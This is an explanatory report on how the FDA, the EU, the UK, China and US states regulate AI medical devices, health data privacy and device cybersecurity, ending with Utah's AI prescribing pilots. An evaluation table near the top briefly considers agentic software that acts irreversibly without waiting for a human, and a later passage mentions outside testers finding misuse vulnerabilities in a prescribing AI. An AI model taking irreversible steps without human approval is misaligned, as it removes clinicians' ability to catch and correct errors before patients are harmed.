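| Clinical proficiency | Whether it follows current guidelines, asks for missing information, and calculates doses correctly |
| Generalizability | Whether its answers stay consistent when users rephrase a question, speak a dialect or belong to a different patient group |
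| Agentic conduct | For software that plans and carries out several steps, whether it notices failed steps and waits for a human before an irreversible one |

Clinical confirmation could take five forms. A maker of report-drafting software might test it on old X-rays, or use *shadow deployment*, in which the software drafts reports on current patients but their doctors never see the drafts. Clinicians could judge its output on real cases, and trained actors could play patients to test a conversational product. The most demanding form is a prospective study, which the FDA would not require for every device.

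A passing mark is harder to set for free text than for a yes-or-no answer. The FDA suggested comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The result depends heavily on which clinicians testers choose, since report-drafting software might match a median general practitioner reading a chest X-ray but fall well short of a median radiologist. It also depends on whether testers measure the software alone or together with the doctor who corrects its drafts.

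Passing an exam is weaker evidence of competence for a language model than for a medical student. A student who answers a hard question correctly has usually learned the easier material beneath it, but a model can pass a hard test and fail on a simple case. The test questions may also have been in the model's training data, which the FDA acknowledges can happen with public benchmarks. The agency would accept another language model as a judge of the answers if the judge were qualified and independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer. That would make large tests affordable, although two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

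Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers the proposed test methods reasonable but not very new, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation resemble the verification and validation that all device makers perform. Lenz sees a bigger gap in the FDA's lack of discussion of how to specify what a device should do when its software's outputs vary. Makers normally write this specification before testing and derive their pass marks from it.

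### Less evidence before sale, more after it

The discussion paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for *drift*, a gradual change in performance as patients, data or the underlying model change.

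Innolitics has argued for this trade since 2024. A premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and a small company has to pay for the study before earning anything. Monitoring continues after each update and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Innolitics prepares such applications for clients and has a commercial interest in a lighter process, but its point that a study tests only one version is especially relevant to a device whose foundation model can change.

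The trade depends on good monitoring. If report-drafting software misses a small tumor and a hurried radiologist signs the draft, people may not connect the late diagnosis a year afterwards with the software. To catch such errors, clinicians would have to re-read a sample of the images, including those on which the software reported nothing, and this costs money for as long as the product is in use. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working well but that this is "not always happening".

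The FDA's record is also a reason for caution. Lenz notes that existing guidance already allows monitoring after sale to make up for some uncertainty before it, but that the FDA has been reluctant to accept this in practice. In April, the agency refused to exempt radiology software from review. Its August question is consistent with that refusal only if the FDA can evaluate and enforce the monitoring.

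### What the commenters disagree about

The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The number shows interest in the subject, but the comments don't measure wider opinion because they came from people and companies with a stake who chose to write.

Business groups broadly accept the grid but want it to cover fewer products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls the two axes a meaningful advance but asks the agency to refine them and to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. Some patient advocates want broader regulation. Luis Gil Abinader of the nonprofit Generation Patient told MedTech Dive that AI companions and chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. The FDA would have difficulty regulating a general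 chatbot whose maker disclaims any medical purpose, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

Responsibility for errors is also disputed. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of generative devices, because the makers are best able to evaluate them. This argument is convincing for faults in the model, which a doctor has no means of testing, but weaker for faults in use, such as when a hospital gives its radiologists so little time that they sign drafts unread. The FDA can require makers to test and monitor their devices, but state courts largely decide who pays an injured patient.

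A device maker's position is uncertain if another company supplies the foundation model. The FDA proposed a voluntary *master file*, in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information about training data, known failures and plans for updates. Device makers could then refer to the file without seeing its contents. The agency already uses similar files for drugs, for example to record the composition of a gel capsule. But a capsule supplier depends on drug companies for its sales, whereas medical devices are a small market for the developer of a general model. The FDA recognizes that such developers have little incentive to disclose this information, and a master file would not prevent them from changing the model.

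Doubts about the FDA's legal authority concern both monitoring and the practice of medicine. The agency can already order postmarket studies of some class II and III devices, such as those whose failure would probably have serious health consequences. Requiring benchmarks to be repeated indefinitely as a condition of a lighter review would go further. Lenz thinks the premarket proposals fit existing procedures but the monitoring proposals may require new powers. The FDA deliberately left the question open.

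The other doubt is about the FDA's authority, because the agency authorizes products while states license doctors. Some legal experts question whether that authority covers devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The objection is weak for software that drafts a report for a radiologist to check, since the FDA has long cleared tools that help doctors interpret images. It is stronger for software that prescribes on its own, because a federal finding that the software is competent would resemble a license to practice.

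In an earlier round of comments in January 2025, AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, said the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

### Britain's proposal for staged permission

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), a British advisory body, published similar ideas on September 10, three weeks after the FDA published its paper. Its recommendations to the government include staged authorization and continuous monitoring. Under staged authorization, a maker first gets permission for limited use and gains broader permission as evidence accumulates, much as Japan's two-step approval already allows for some software.

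Staged release addresses a weakness in the trade the FDA is considering. If report-drafting software is first released to only a few hospitals, an undetected fault harms fewer patients, and those hospitals can agree to the extra reading that useful monitoring requires. But staging delays access elsewhere, and results from a few well-prepared hospitals may not hold in busier ones.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare also had a wider remit than the FDA's device center. It considered clinical practice, accountability and the governance of health organizations as well as the product, which suits a country where one public system provides most care. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and it held public deliberation events, professional roundtables and discussions with groups that policymakers seldom hear from. Its recommendations are not binding, and the government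 has promised a separate response.

### Law, guidance and proposals

Much of the discussion about adaptive and generative AI concerns rules that do not yet exist.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| PCCPs in the US | Law since December 2022; the FDA's August 2025 guidance on them is final but not binding |
| Review of design changes under the MDR | Law |
| The AI Act's exemption for planned changes | Enacted; due to apply to devices from August 2028 |
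| PCCPs under the MDR | Proposal in the EU device reform |
| Japan's IDATEN | Law |
| China's change registration | Law; the test for retrained models comes from a review guideline |
| The FDA's risk grid, competency tests and monitoring trade for generative AI | Discussion paper, a step before draft guidance |
| Staged authorization in the UK | Recommendation to the government |

Covington estimates that formal US policy on generative devices may be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on adaptive AI in 2019 and its final guidance on change plans five years later, and made policy through individual decisions in the meantime. A company that wants to sell report-drafting software in the US in 2027 will have to use the ordinary routes. If the FDA grants its De Novo request, the special controls the agency writes for its product will apply to every similar product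 that follows, perhaps well before the agency settles its general policy.

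## Privacy and cybersecurity rules for connected devices

A company with permission to sell a connected health device must also follow separate rules on the data the device collects and the security of its software. In the US, the privacy rules depend mainly on who holds the data. HIPAA protects a heart rate reading in a hospital's records, but usually not the same reading in a watch company's database. In the EU, the GDPR protects the reading in both places.

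### Whom HIPAA binds, and to what

HIPAA applies to *covered entities*: health plans, clearinghouses that convert claims into standard formats, and providers who send certain transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. A doctor who takes only cash and never bills electronically may not be covered. It also applies to *business associates*, companies that handle identifiable health information on a covered entity's behalf, such as a firm that hosts a hospital's records. Nobody else has to comply, according to the federal health department, HHS. An employer's health plan is a covered entity. In June 2026, HHS (2026) announced a settlement of a ransomware investigation with the employee benefit plans of Spencer Gifts, a retail chain.

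Three sets of regulations contain most of the duties under HIPAA. One of them, the Privacy Rule, lets a hospital use identifiable health information for treatment, payment and routine operations without asking the patient. The hospital may also disclose information for 12 public purposes, such as public health and some research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026). For most other uses, it needs the patient's written authorization. Patients may see, copy and ask to correct their records.

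The Security Rule covers electronic information only. Hospitals and their business associates must analyze the risks to their data, control and record access to it, train staff, and plan for emergencies. HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule* explains that some measures are "required" and others "addressable". Encryption is addressable, so a small clinic may use an adequate alternative if encryption is unreasonable for it, but it must document its reasons.

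HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* gives a covered entity up to 60 days to notify the people affected by a breach of unencrypted information. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the entity must also notify the government within that time, and often the local media. A business associate reports the breach to the covered entity it works for.

### One reading, two watches

Suppose a woman in Seattle buys a watch that records her heart rate and stores it in the maker's cloud. A nearby hospital gives the same model to a man recovering from heart surgery and pays the maker to monitor him. His readings go straight into his medical chart. One evening both watches record a heart rate of 112.

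HIPAA covers a watch's readings when a healthcare provider hires the developer to monitor patients, but not when consumers use the watch for their own purposes. HHS's *Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016) makes this distinction for apps, treating the developer as a business associate in the first case but not the second, and the same legal test applies to watches. Medcurity's *Do Fitness Trackers and Health Apps Need HIPAA Compliance?*, an article from a compliance vendor, applies the test to a wearable that a cardiology practice prescribes for remote monitoring.

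| | The watch she bought | The watch the hospital supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's legal position | Consumer company | Business associate of the hospital |
| Main privacy rules | Federal Trade Commission rules and Washington's My Health My Data Act | HIPAA |
| Sale of the reading to an advertiser | Only with her signed authorization, under Washington law | Only with his signed authorization |
| Right to have the reading deleted | Yes, under Washington law | None under HIPAA |
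| Notice after a breach | From the maker, within 60 days | From the hospital, within 60 days |
| Private lawsuit | Possible under Washington law | Not under HIPAA itself |

The woman has more control over her reading than the man has over his, but only because she lives in Washington. In a state without a similar law, she would depend mostly on federal consumer protection and the company's privacy policy. This analysis applies whether or not either watch counts as a medical device.

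A copy of a reading can also have a different legal status from the original. If the woman sends her reading to her doctor, HIPAA protects the copy in her chart but not the one the company keeps, even if the doctor recommended that she buy the watch. If the man downloads his chart and loads it into an app he chose, the app's developer has no HIPAA duties toward that copy. A developer may serve both markets with the same product, but HHS advises keeping the two sets of data separate.

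A new federal rule will make it easier to move records into apps. HHS published the update to the Privacy Rule on November 19, 2026, and it takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Covered entities then have 180 days to comply. They will have to answer requests for records within 15 days instead of 30, with one possible 30-day extension, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). Patients can have electronic records sent to a "personal health application", an app that serves the individual and is not managed by a covered entity or business associate.

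The change will help people with complicated illnesses. Kristen Valdes, who runs a health-data company, said she used more than 40 patient portals for her daughter's rare disease (Health Data Management, *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients' access through personal health apps*, 2026). But records sent to a personal health app lose HIPAA's protection, so the rule makes consumer privacy law more important.

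### What protects data outside HIPAA

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a separate Health Breach Notification Rule for companies outside HIPAA. The rule applies to an electronic record of a person's health information that can draw on several sources and that the person mainly controls. A watch app that takes readings from a sensor and lets the user enter symptoms or import data from other apps normally qualifies, even if the user never does either.

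A company with such an app must notify users within 60 days of a breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the company must notify the FTC at the same time. Amendments to the rule that took effect in July 2024 expressly define a company's own unauthorized disclosure as a breach. The FTC had already taken this view in 2023, when GoodRx, a drug-discount service, agreed to pay $1.5 million over claims that it shared users' health information with advertising companies without permission.

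The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule is much narrower than HIPAA. It requires companies to report breaches but does not specify security measures or limit how much data they may collect. The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as selling heart rate data after promising not to share it. A company that discloses its practices in a long privacy policy is harder to challenge.

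Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers personal information that identifies someone's health status, expressly including vital signs and bodily measurements. A company must get consent to collect more data than it needs for the service the customer asked for, and separate consent to share the data. To sell the data, it needs a signed authorization that expires after a year. Customers can have their data deleted, including from backups, and can sue under the state's consumer protection law. The Act excludes information that HIPAA protects.

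Nevada has a similar law but doesn't allow private lawsuits. California extends its medical confidentiality law to some apps and devices that store medical information for consumers. Many other states have general privacy laws with extra conditions for sensitive data. A watch company that sells nationwide therefore has to follow different rules for the same heart rate data, depending on where the customer lives.

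Federal law often overrides conflicting state law (*preemption*), but HIPAA generally leaves state privacy law in place if it protects patients more strictly or gives them better access to their records. California, for instance, gives hospitals 15 business days to report unlawful access to patient records, compared with 60 days under federal law. The state already required copies of records within 15 days, so the new federal deadline will change little there.

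### The unfinished revision of the Security Rule

HHS proposed a major revision of the Security Rule on January 6, 2025, but has not adopted it, so the older, flexible rule still applies.

The proposal would remove most of the distinction between required and addressable measures. Hospitals and business associates would have to encrypt data, use multi-factor authentication, scan for vulnerabilities every six months and run penetration tests every year. They would also need plans to restore critical systems within 72 hours. HHS estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion. The maker of the hospital's watch would have to carry out a list of specific duties instead of judging what security is reasonable.

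Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025) reported in November 2025 that the government still planned to finish the revision in May 2026. The government's next regulatory agenda moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a "long-term action", according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). In *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine takes the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finish at least part of the revision, probably the less controversial proposals.

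The date and other details in the agenda are unreliable. Because the agenda listed a separate, later proposal on the deadline for giving patients their records, Davis Wright Tremaine expected the Privacy Rule update to leave that deadline unchanged. But HHS shortened the deadline in the November update.

Some objections concern clarity. *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), from the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic health records, points out that the proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The proposal would also require passwords to follow unnamed "authoritative" recommendations. This open wording lets the rule keep up with technology, but a small company may not know which standard an investigator will apply.

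### Health data under the GDPR

A company outside the EU must comply with the GDPR if it offers its product to people in the EU or monitors their behavior there. The law therefore applies to the makers of both watches if they sell them in Berlin.

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. The maker of a consumer watch will usually need the wearer's explicit consent. A hospital can rely on the exception for medical care, and researchers may use the one for scientific research, with safeguards that partly depend on national law. All of them also need one of the general legal grounds in Article 6. A company that decides how to use the data must report most breaches to a national authority within 72 hours, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

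Health data may leave the EU only under certain conditions, such as a Commission decision that the destination country protects personal data adequately. The Commission's 2023 decision on the US, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025, covers only companies that certify under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. Other companies generally use standard contract clauses approved by the Commission and must check whether the destination country's laws would undermine them.

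If a separate company's nurses in Boston watch live readings stored on a server in Frankfurt, EU data protection authorities treat that as a transfer to the US, even if nobody copies a file. Storing data on a European server therefore does not avoid the transfer rules if staff abroad can read it.

Taylor Wessing's *A European Perspective #1* (2026) emphasizes that the GDPR applies alongside the MDR and the AI Act when a company trains a medical model. The AI Act may require a maker to check its data for gaps between ethnic groups, but the maker needs a legal ground under privacy law to hold data on ethnicity. In November 2025, the Commission proposed wider permission to use sensitive data to detect bias. It also proposed allowing incidental use of health data in AI development, with safeguards, according to Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus*.

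### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, created by Regulation (EU) 2025/327, will give developers another way to obtain training data. Its main rules on reuse start to apply in March 2029 and will extend to some other types of data in 2031. Hospitals and other data holders will have to make many kinds of health data available, including data from medical devices and wellness apps.

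A company that wants to train a chest X-ray model will apply to a national *health data access body*. If that body grants a permit, the company will work with the images inside a secure computing environment and may take out only anonymous results. The regulation expressly allows the training and testing of medical algorithms, but it forbids using the data for advertising or for decisions that harm people, such as raising their insurance premiums. Patients will be able to opt out.

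This could spare a company separate negotiations with dozens of hospitals, but some national differences will remain because member states may keep extra protections for sensitive data such as genetic information. The secure environments must generally be in the EU or in a country with an adequacy decision, so a company that usually trains its models on its own servers in California may have to move its software to the data. Under a similar system, Hungary has allowed controlled access to anonymized national health data for AI development since January 2026, according to Taylor Wessing.

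### Chinese and American limits on exports

China's Personal Information Protection Law treats health data as sensitive. A company that sends such data abroad must normally get the person's separate consent and assess the risks. Under rules from March 2024, a company that has exported sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people since January 1 of the current year must use an official standard contract or obtain a certification. At 10,000 people or more, it needs a security assessment by the national internet regulator. Exceptions include emergencies. Separate health-ministry rules from 2014 bar medical institutions from storing patient information on foreign servers.

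HIPAA does not ban storing or viewing data abroad, but some states do. Florida requires many health care providers to keep electronic patient records in the US or Canada, and Texas has required storage in the US since January 2026.

The US Department of Justice has had a separate national security rule in force since April 2025. It restricts access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data by six "countries of concern", including China and Russia, and by companies and people linked to them. For health data, the threshold is 10,000 people within 12 months. Vital signs and exercise logs count as health data, so the rule can cover a fitness company that is outside HIPAA. A US company may not sell or license such data to a Chinese company. It may hire a Chinese vendor or cloud provider only if it follows federal security requirements that prevent the vendor from accessing usable data.

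The rule exempts data that a foreign regulator requires to authorize a device, if the company has removed or coded patients' identities. An American company can therefore still send required test results to China's NMPA.

| Rule | Training a model | Cloud hosting | Remote monitoring from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Patient authorization, a research exception or de-identified data | Contract with the host, even if it holds only encrypted data | Allowed with a contract and safeguards |
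| US Justice Department rule | No sale or license of bulk data to countries of concern | Restricted if the host has links to those countries | Restricted if their staff can see bulk data |
| GDPR | Needs an exception for health data and a legal ground | Allowed outside the EU with transfer safeguards | Counts as a transfer if a separate company views the data |
| European Health Data Space | Permit and a secure environment, mostly from 2029 | EU or a country with an adequacy decision | Not the purpose of its permits |
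| China | Export needs a contract, certification or security assessment | Medical institutions must store data in China | Access from abroad counts as an export |

These regimes also differ on when data stop being personal. HIPAA no longer applies to patient data once a hospital removes 18 listed identifiers and does not know that the rest could identify a patient, or once an expert finds the risk of identification very small. The Justice Department's rule still applies to such data, because a hostile government might be able to match them with other records.

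Suppose an American hospital group removes the identifiers from chest X-rays of 20,000 patients. HIPAA allows it to license the images to an AI developer without asking anyone. The Justice Department's rule, however, prohibits licensing them to a developer in Shenzhen, and allows licensing them to one in Munich only if the contract forbids resale to a country of concern. The Munich developer then has to decide whether it can reasonably trace any image back to a patient, because if it can, the images are personal data under the GDPR.

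The European Commission has proposed clarifying in the GDPR that coded data is not personal data for a company with no reasonable means of identifying the patient. Sidley notes that the EU's Court of Justice had already moved in this direction in *EDPS v SRB*. The change would help developers that receive coded images from hospitals, but the images would still be personal data for the hospitals because they hold the key to the code.

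### Security as part of device law

Privacy law and device law can apply to the same defect. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that the Contec CMS8000, a bedside patient monitor made by a Chinese company, sent patient data to a fixed internet address and could let someone at that address run files on the monitor. The FDA warned that an intruder could make the monitor malfunction and told hospitals that relied on its remote features to unplug it, though the agency knew of no injuries. A hospital with sound contracts with all its vendors could still have exposed its patients to these risks. The security firm Claroty later judged that an insecure design was more likely than a deliberate backdoor.

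Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act deals with such defects before sale. It applies to applications filed since March 29, 2023, for a "cyber device", and the FDA reads the term broadly. Under its guidance, a Bluetooth link or a USB port can be enough to make a device able to connect to the internet. The maker has three main duties:

- It must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a way for outside researchers to report them.
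- It must design and maintain the device and related systems, such as update servers, so that they are reasonably secure. It must fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular, justified schedule, and critical ones as soon as possible.
- It must provide a *software bill of materials*, a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in its software.

The list of software components matters because one flawed component can be in thousands of products. When researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, in December 2021, many hospitals could not tell which of their devices contained it. For an AI-enabled device, the list would include the machine-learning library, but the statute does not mention training data or model weights, so the list would not show that someone had tampered with the training images.

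The FDA updated its general guidance on device cybersecurity in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The guidance recommends a threat model, system diagrams, penetration tests and an end-of-support date for each component. Section 524B does not apply to a device cleared before March 2023 unless its maker files a new application, and hospitals often keep equipment for a decade or more.

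### The European requirements

The MDR has no equivalent of section 524B. Annex I of the MDR requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account, and to specify the minimum hardware, network and security requirements for running it safely. It does not mention a software bill of materials or a schedule for patches. EU guidance, MDCG 2019-16, gives more detail, and the notified body checks the manufacturer's work. From August 2028, the AI Act is due to require protection against attacks on the AI model itself.

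The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, exempts products covered by the MDR or IVDR but applies to a watch sold purely for wellness. Since September 2026, makers of products the act covers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability. From December 2027, they must also draw up a software bill of materials and provide security updates for a stated support period, normally at least five years. The act classes wearables for health monitoring as "important" products, which need an outside assessment if the maker has not applied recognized standards.

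A watch classed as a wellness product is therefore exempt from section 524B in the US but subject to the more detailed security law in the EU. The Commission's proposed device reform would narrow the EU's gap between wellness products and medical devices by requiring makers of medical devices to report exploited vulnerabilities too.

### One security file for two markets

A company that sells a medical heart monitor in both the US and the EU can do most of the technical security work once. The monitor faces the same threats in both markets, and both the FDA and European reviewers accept work based on IEC 81001-5-1, an international standard for secure health software. It makes sense to write the shared documentation for the market that requires more detail, usually the US.

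| Part of the file | Can one version serve both? | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and security risk analysis | Yes | Each regulator wants references to its own requirements |
| Penetration tests and other test results | Yes | They must cover the version sold in each market |
| Software bill of materials | Yes | US law requires it; the MDR does not |
| Plan for vulnerabilities and patches | Mostly | US law sets two speeds for patches |
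| Instructions for hospitals | Partly | The MDR requires minimum IT measures, and EU countries require their own languages |
| Incident reporting procedure | No | Authorities, triggers and deadlines differ |
| Privacy documents | No | HIPAA contracts do not meet the GDPR's requirements |

Incident reporting rules are the hardest to combine. Suppose an intruder breaks into the monitoring service, copies readings from patients in both cities and switches off some alarms, and a patient suffers serious harm. In the EU, the company may have to warn a national cybersecurity authority within 24 hours under the NIS2 directive, which covers many medium-sized and large device makers. The hospital in Berlin has 72 hours to report the data breach. The company must also report the injury to a device authority, within 10 days if the harm was unexpected and within 15 days otherwise.

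In the US, the company generally has 30 days to report the injury to the FDA, and 10 working days to report any correction it starts in order to reduce a health risk. The hospital in Boston has up to 60 days to tell its patients about the copied data, though state deadlines may be shorter. The company can investigate the attack once, but it must send the first European warning before it is likely to know whether anyone was hurt.

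The FDA does not normally require a new 510(k) for a patch that only strengthens security, while in the EU the company follows the change procedure it has agreed with its notified body. If retraining has led to different model versions in the two markets, the company must also keep a separate component list for each.

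## Rules that US states and EU member states add

FDA clearance lets a company sell a device throughout the United States, but it does not determine how hospitals may use it. States license doctors and nurses, decide which tasks require a license, regulate much of health insurance and enforce their own consumer protection laws. EU countries share one device law, but each decides which devices to pay for.

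In September 2026, California's governor signed a law that probably bars hospitals from skipping a radiologist's review when a chest X-ray program such as Annalise Enterprise finds nothing abnormal.

### State laws on AI in care

Most of these laws bind the people and organizations that use AI, not the companies that make it.

| Law | In force | Whom it binds | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | Label AI-written clinical messages that no clinician has reviewed |
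| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Health plans and insurers | Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity |
| California AB 1979 | January 2027 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | AI may not independently perform a task that requires a license |
| Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | August 2025 | Anyone offering therapy | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, with AI in a supporting role |
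| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | Health care practitioners | Review records made with AI and tell patients about its use in diagnosis |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Companies that review claims for insurers | Automated systems may not make adverse decisions, even in part |
| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | Providers of care | Tell patients about AI by the first day of treatment |

California and Texas both have rules on telling patients about AI, but the rules cover different tools. *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)* (2024), an enacted law in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires a clinic that sends a patient an AI-written message about test results to say so at the top and explain how to reach a person. The clinic is exempt if a licensed provider reads and reviews the message first. This encourages clinics to check messages, though a hurried doctor who clicks "approve"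 also removes the label. The law covers only generative AI, so it does not apply to a program that sorts X-rays.

Texas law allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they stay within their license, review the records it creates and disclose its use. Fines run from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*. HB 149 adds a broader duty to disclose whenever a provider uses an AI system "in relation to health care service or treatment". In an emergency, the provider may tell the patient later.

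The medical association describes HB 149 more narrowly than it is written, as a duty that arises when a patient "interacts with" an AI system. Read literally, the law would require a Houston hospital to tell patients that a program sorts their X-rays, but the association's reading would not require this for software that works in the background, because patients never deal with it. AB 3030 does not require a Los Angeles hospital to disclose such a program.

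### Insurers and medical necessity

Before paying for a scan or an operation, an insurer often checks whether the patient needs it, a process called *utilization review*. California lets insurers use AI for this if they meet several requirements, which AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) sets out in full. The software must use the patient's own history and may not rely solely on data about a group. State regulators must be able to inspect the software.

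Even software that meets these conditions may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The next sentence of the statute reserves every determination of medical necessity to a licensed professional, who must consider the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. A doctor who signs hundreds of software-suggested denials without reading the files would break this rule, though a patient would struggle to prove it. The rule also weakens an argument insurers could make, that automatic approvals remain legal because the ban does not mention them.

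Texas adopted a similar ban in SB 815. A physician who testified for the bill said it would protect access to care from automated decisions, according to the Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025). Doctors also have a financial interest in the ban, because they lose income when insurers refuse to pay.

Neither state can protect all its residents this way, because ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. Most American workers with employer coverage are in such plans.

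### Limits on AI acting alone

California's newest law, AB 1979, bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that requires a license, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can exercise their own judgment when AI informs their care. The law should take effect in January 2027, the usual date for California bills signed this year, according to *AB 1979* (2026) from the bill tracker GovBuddy.

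The final law is weaker than the bill's earlier versions, which are shown in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). One version would have banned AI for any activity that requires a clinician's professional judgment, which might have covered most diagnostic software. A later version would have banned clinical decisions based solely on an AI system's output. The enacted text lets a doctor accept a recommendation without further analysis, as long as the hospital leaves the doctor free to reject it. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and the state's medical board took no side, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

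Using a program to sort X-rays is lawful under AB 1979, because a radiologist reads every image. A hospital that let the program dismiss normal X-rays by itself would probably violate the law, since interpreting an X-ray for diagnosis requires a license. Even if the FDA cleared a program for that purpose, California hospitals might be unable to use it that way.

Illinois imposed a stricter rule on therapy. *Public Act 104-0054* is meant to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems", and allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and for supporting tasks such as keeping notes, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it.

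The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation, according to the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor (2025). The law firm HeplerBroom notes that the law also applies to providers in other states who serve Illinois residents, so an online therapy company has to know where its clients are. Southern Illinois Now reported that the law was also meant to protect the jobs of the state's behavioral health workers. That motive helps explain why the ban applies however well a chatbot performs, though it does not make the safety concern false.

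Whether the ban applies to a product depends partly on how it is marketed, much as wellness status does under FDA policy. HeplerBroom advises companies with AI self-help systems not to claim that they provide therapy or mental health services. Two chatbots could therefore have nearly the same conversation with users in Illinois, and one would be illegal because its maker calls it therapy.

### Utah lets an AI prescribe

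Utah loosens its rules for selected companies. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with a company to set aside a state rule for up to 12 months, with two possible extensions of a year each. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign the agreement. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the main purpose of a pilot is to gather evidence on whether the state should change the rule for everyone.

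In the first medical pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Utah relaxed its rules on licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing to allow this, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce explained in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors were still approving every refill before it reached a pharmacy, and that the board has only an advisory role. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

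The state has since tightened the refill pilot. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total before doctors could stop approving each refill in advance. It now needs 250 within each group of medications. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and the office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits. After five months, reviewing clinicians had agreed with the AI in most cases, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Agreement is a reasonable first test, but it does not measure whether more patients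 stay on their medication or whether the clinicians were right.

In October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI start treatment. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that adults with mild or moderate acne can get a prescription from Nolla Health's app, which costs from $4.99 a month. The AI examines photographs of the face and the patient's answers, then chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It may not prescribe pills, and it must stop or refer the case if, for example, the patient is pregnant or has severe acne.

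ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot that reduces physician review in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterward. Physicians then check only a weekly sample until the pilot ends in October 2027.

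The office describes such pilots differently in its general account. Two physicians must approve each prescription at first, and the company can advance only if agreement with the AI is at least 95% and no safety stops were missed. Later reviews are weekly, then monthly, and cover a sample of at least 10%. For patients, the agreement threshold matters more than the number treated, because a company should not advance merely by treating enough people.

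Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases, but 500 patients are too few to reveal rare harms. Even if none of them suffered serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about one in 170, at the 95% confidence level. That uncertainty is tolerable for acne creams, which are unlikely to cause serious harm, but the same record would be weak support for letting an AI start patients on blood thinners.

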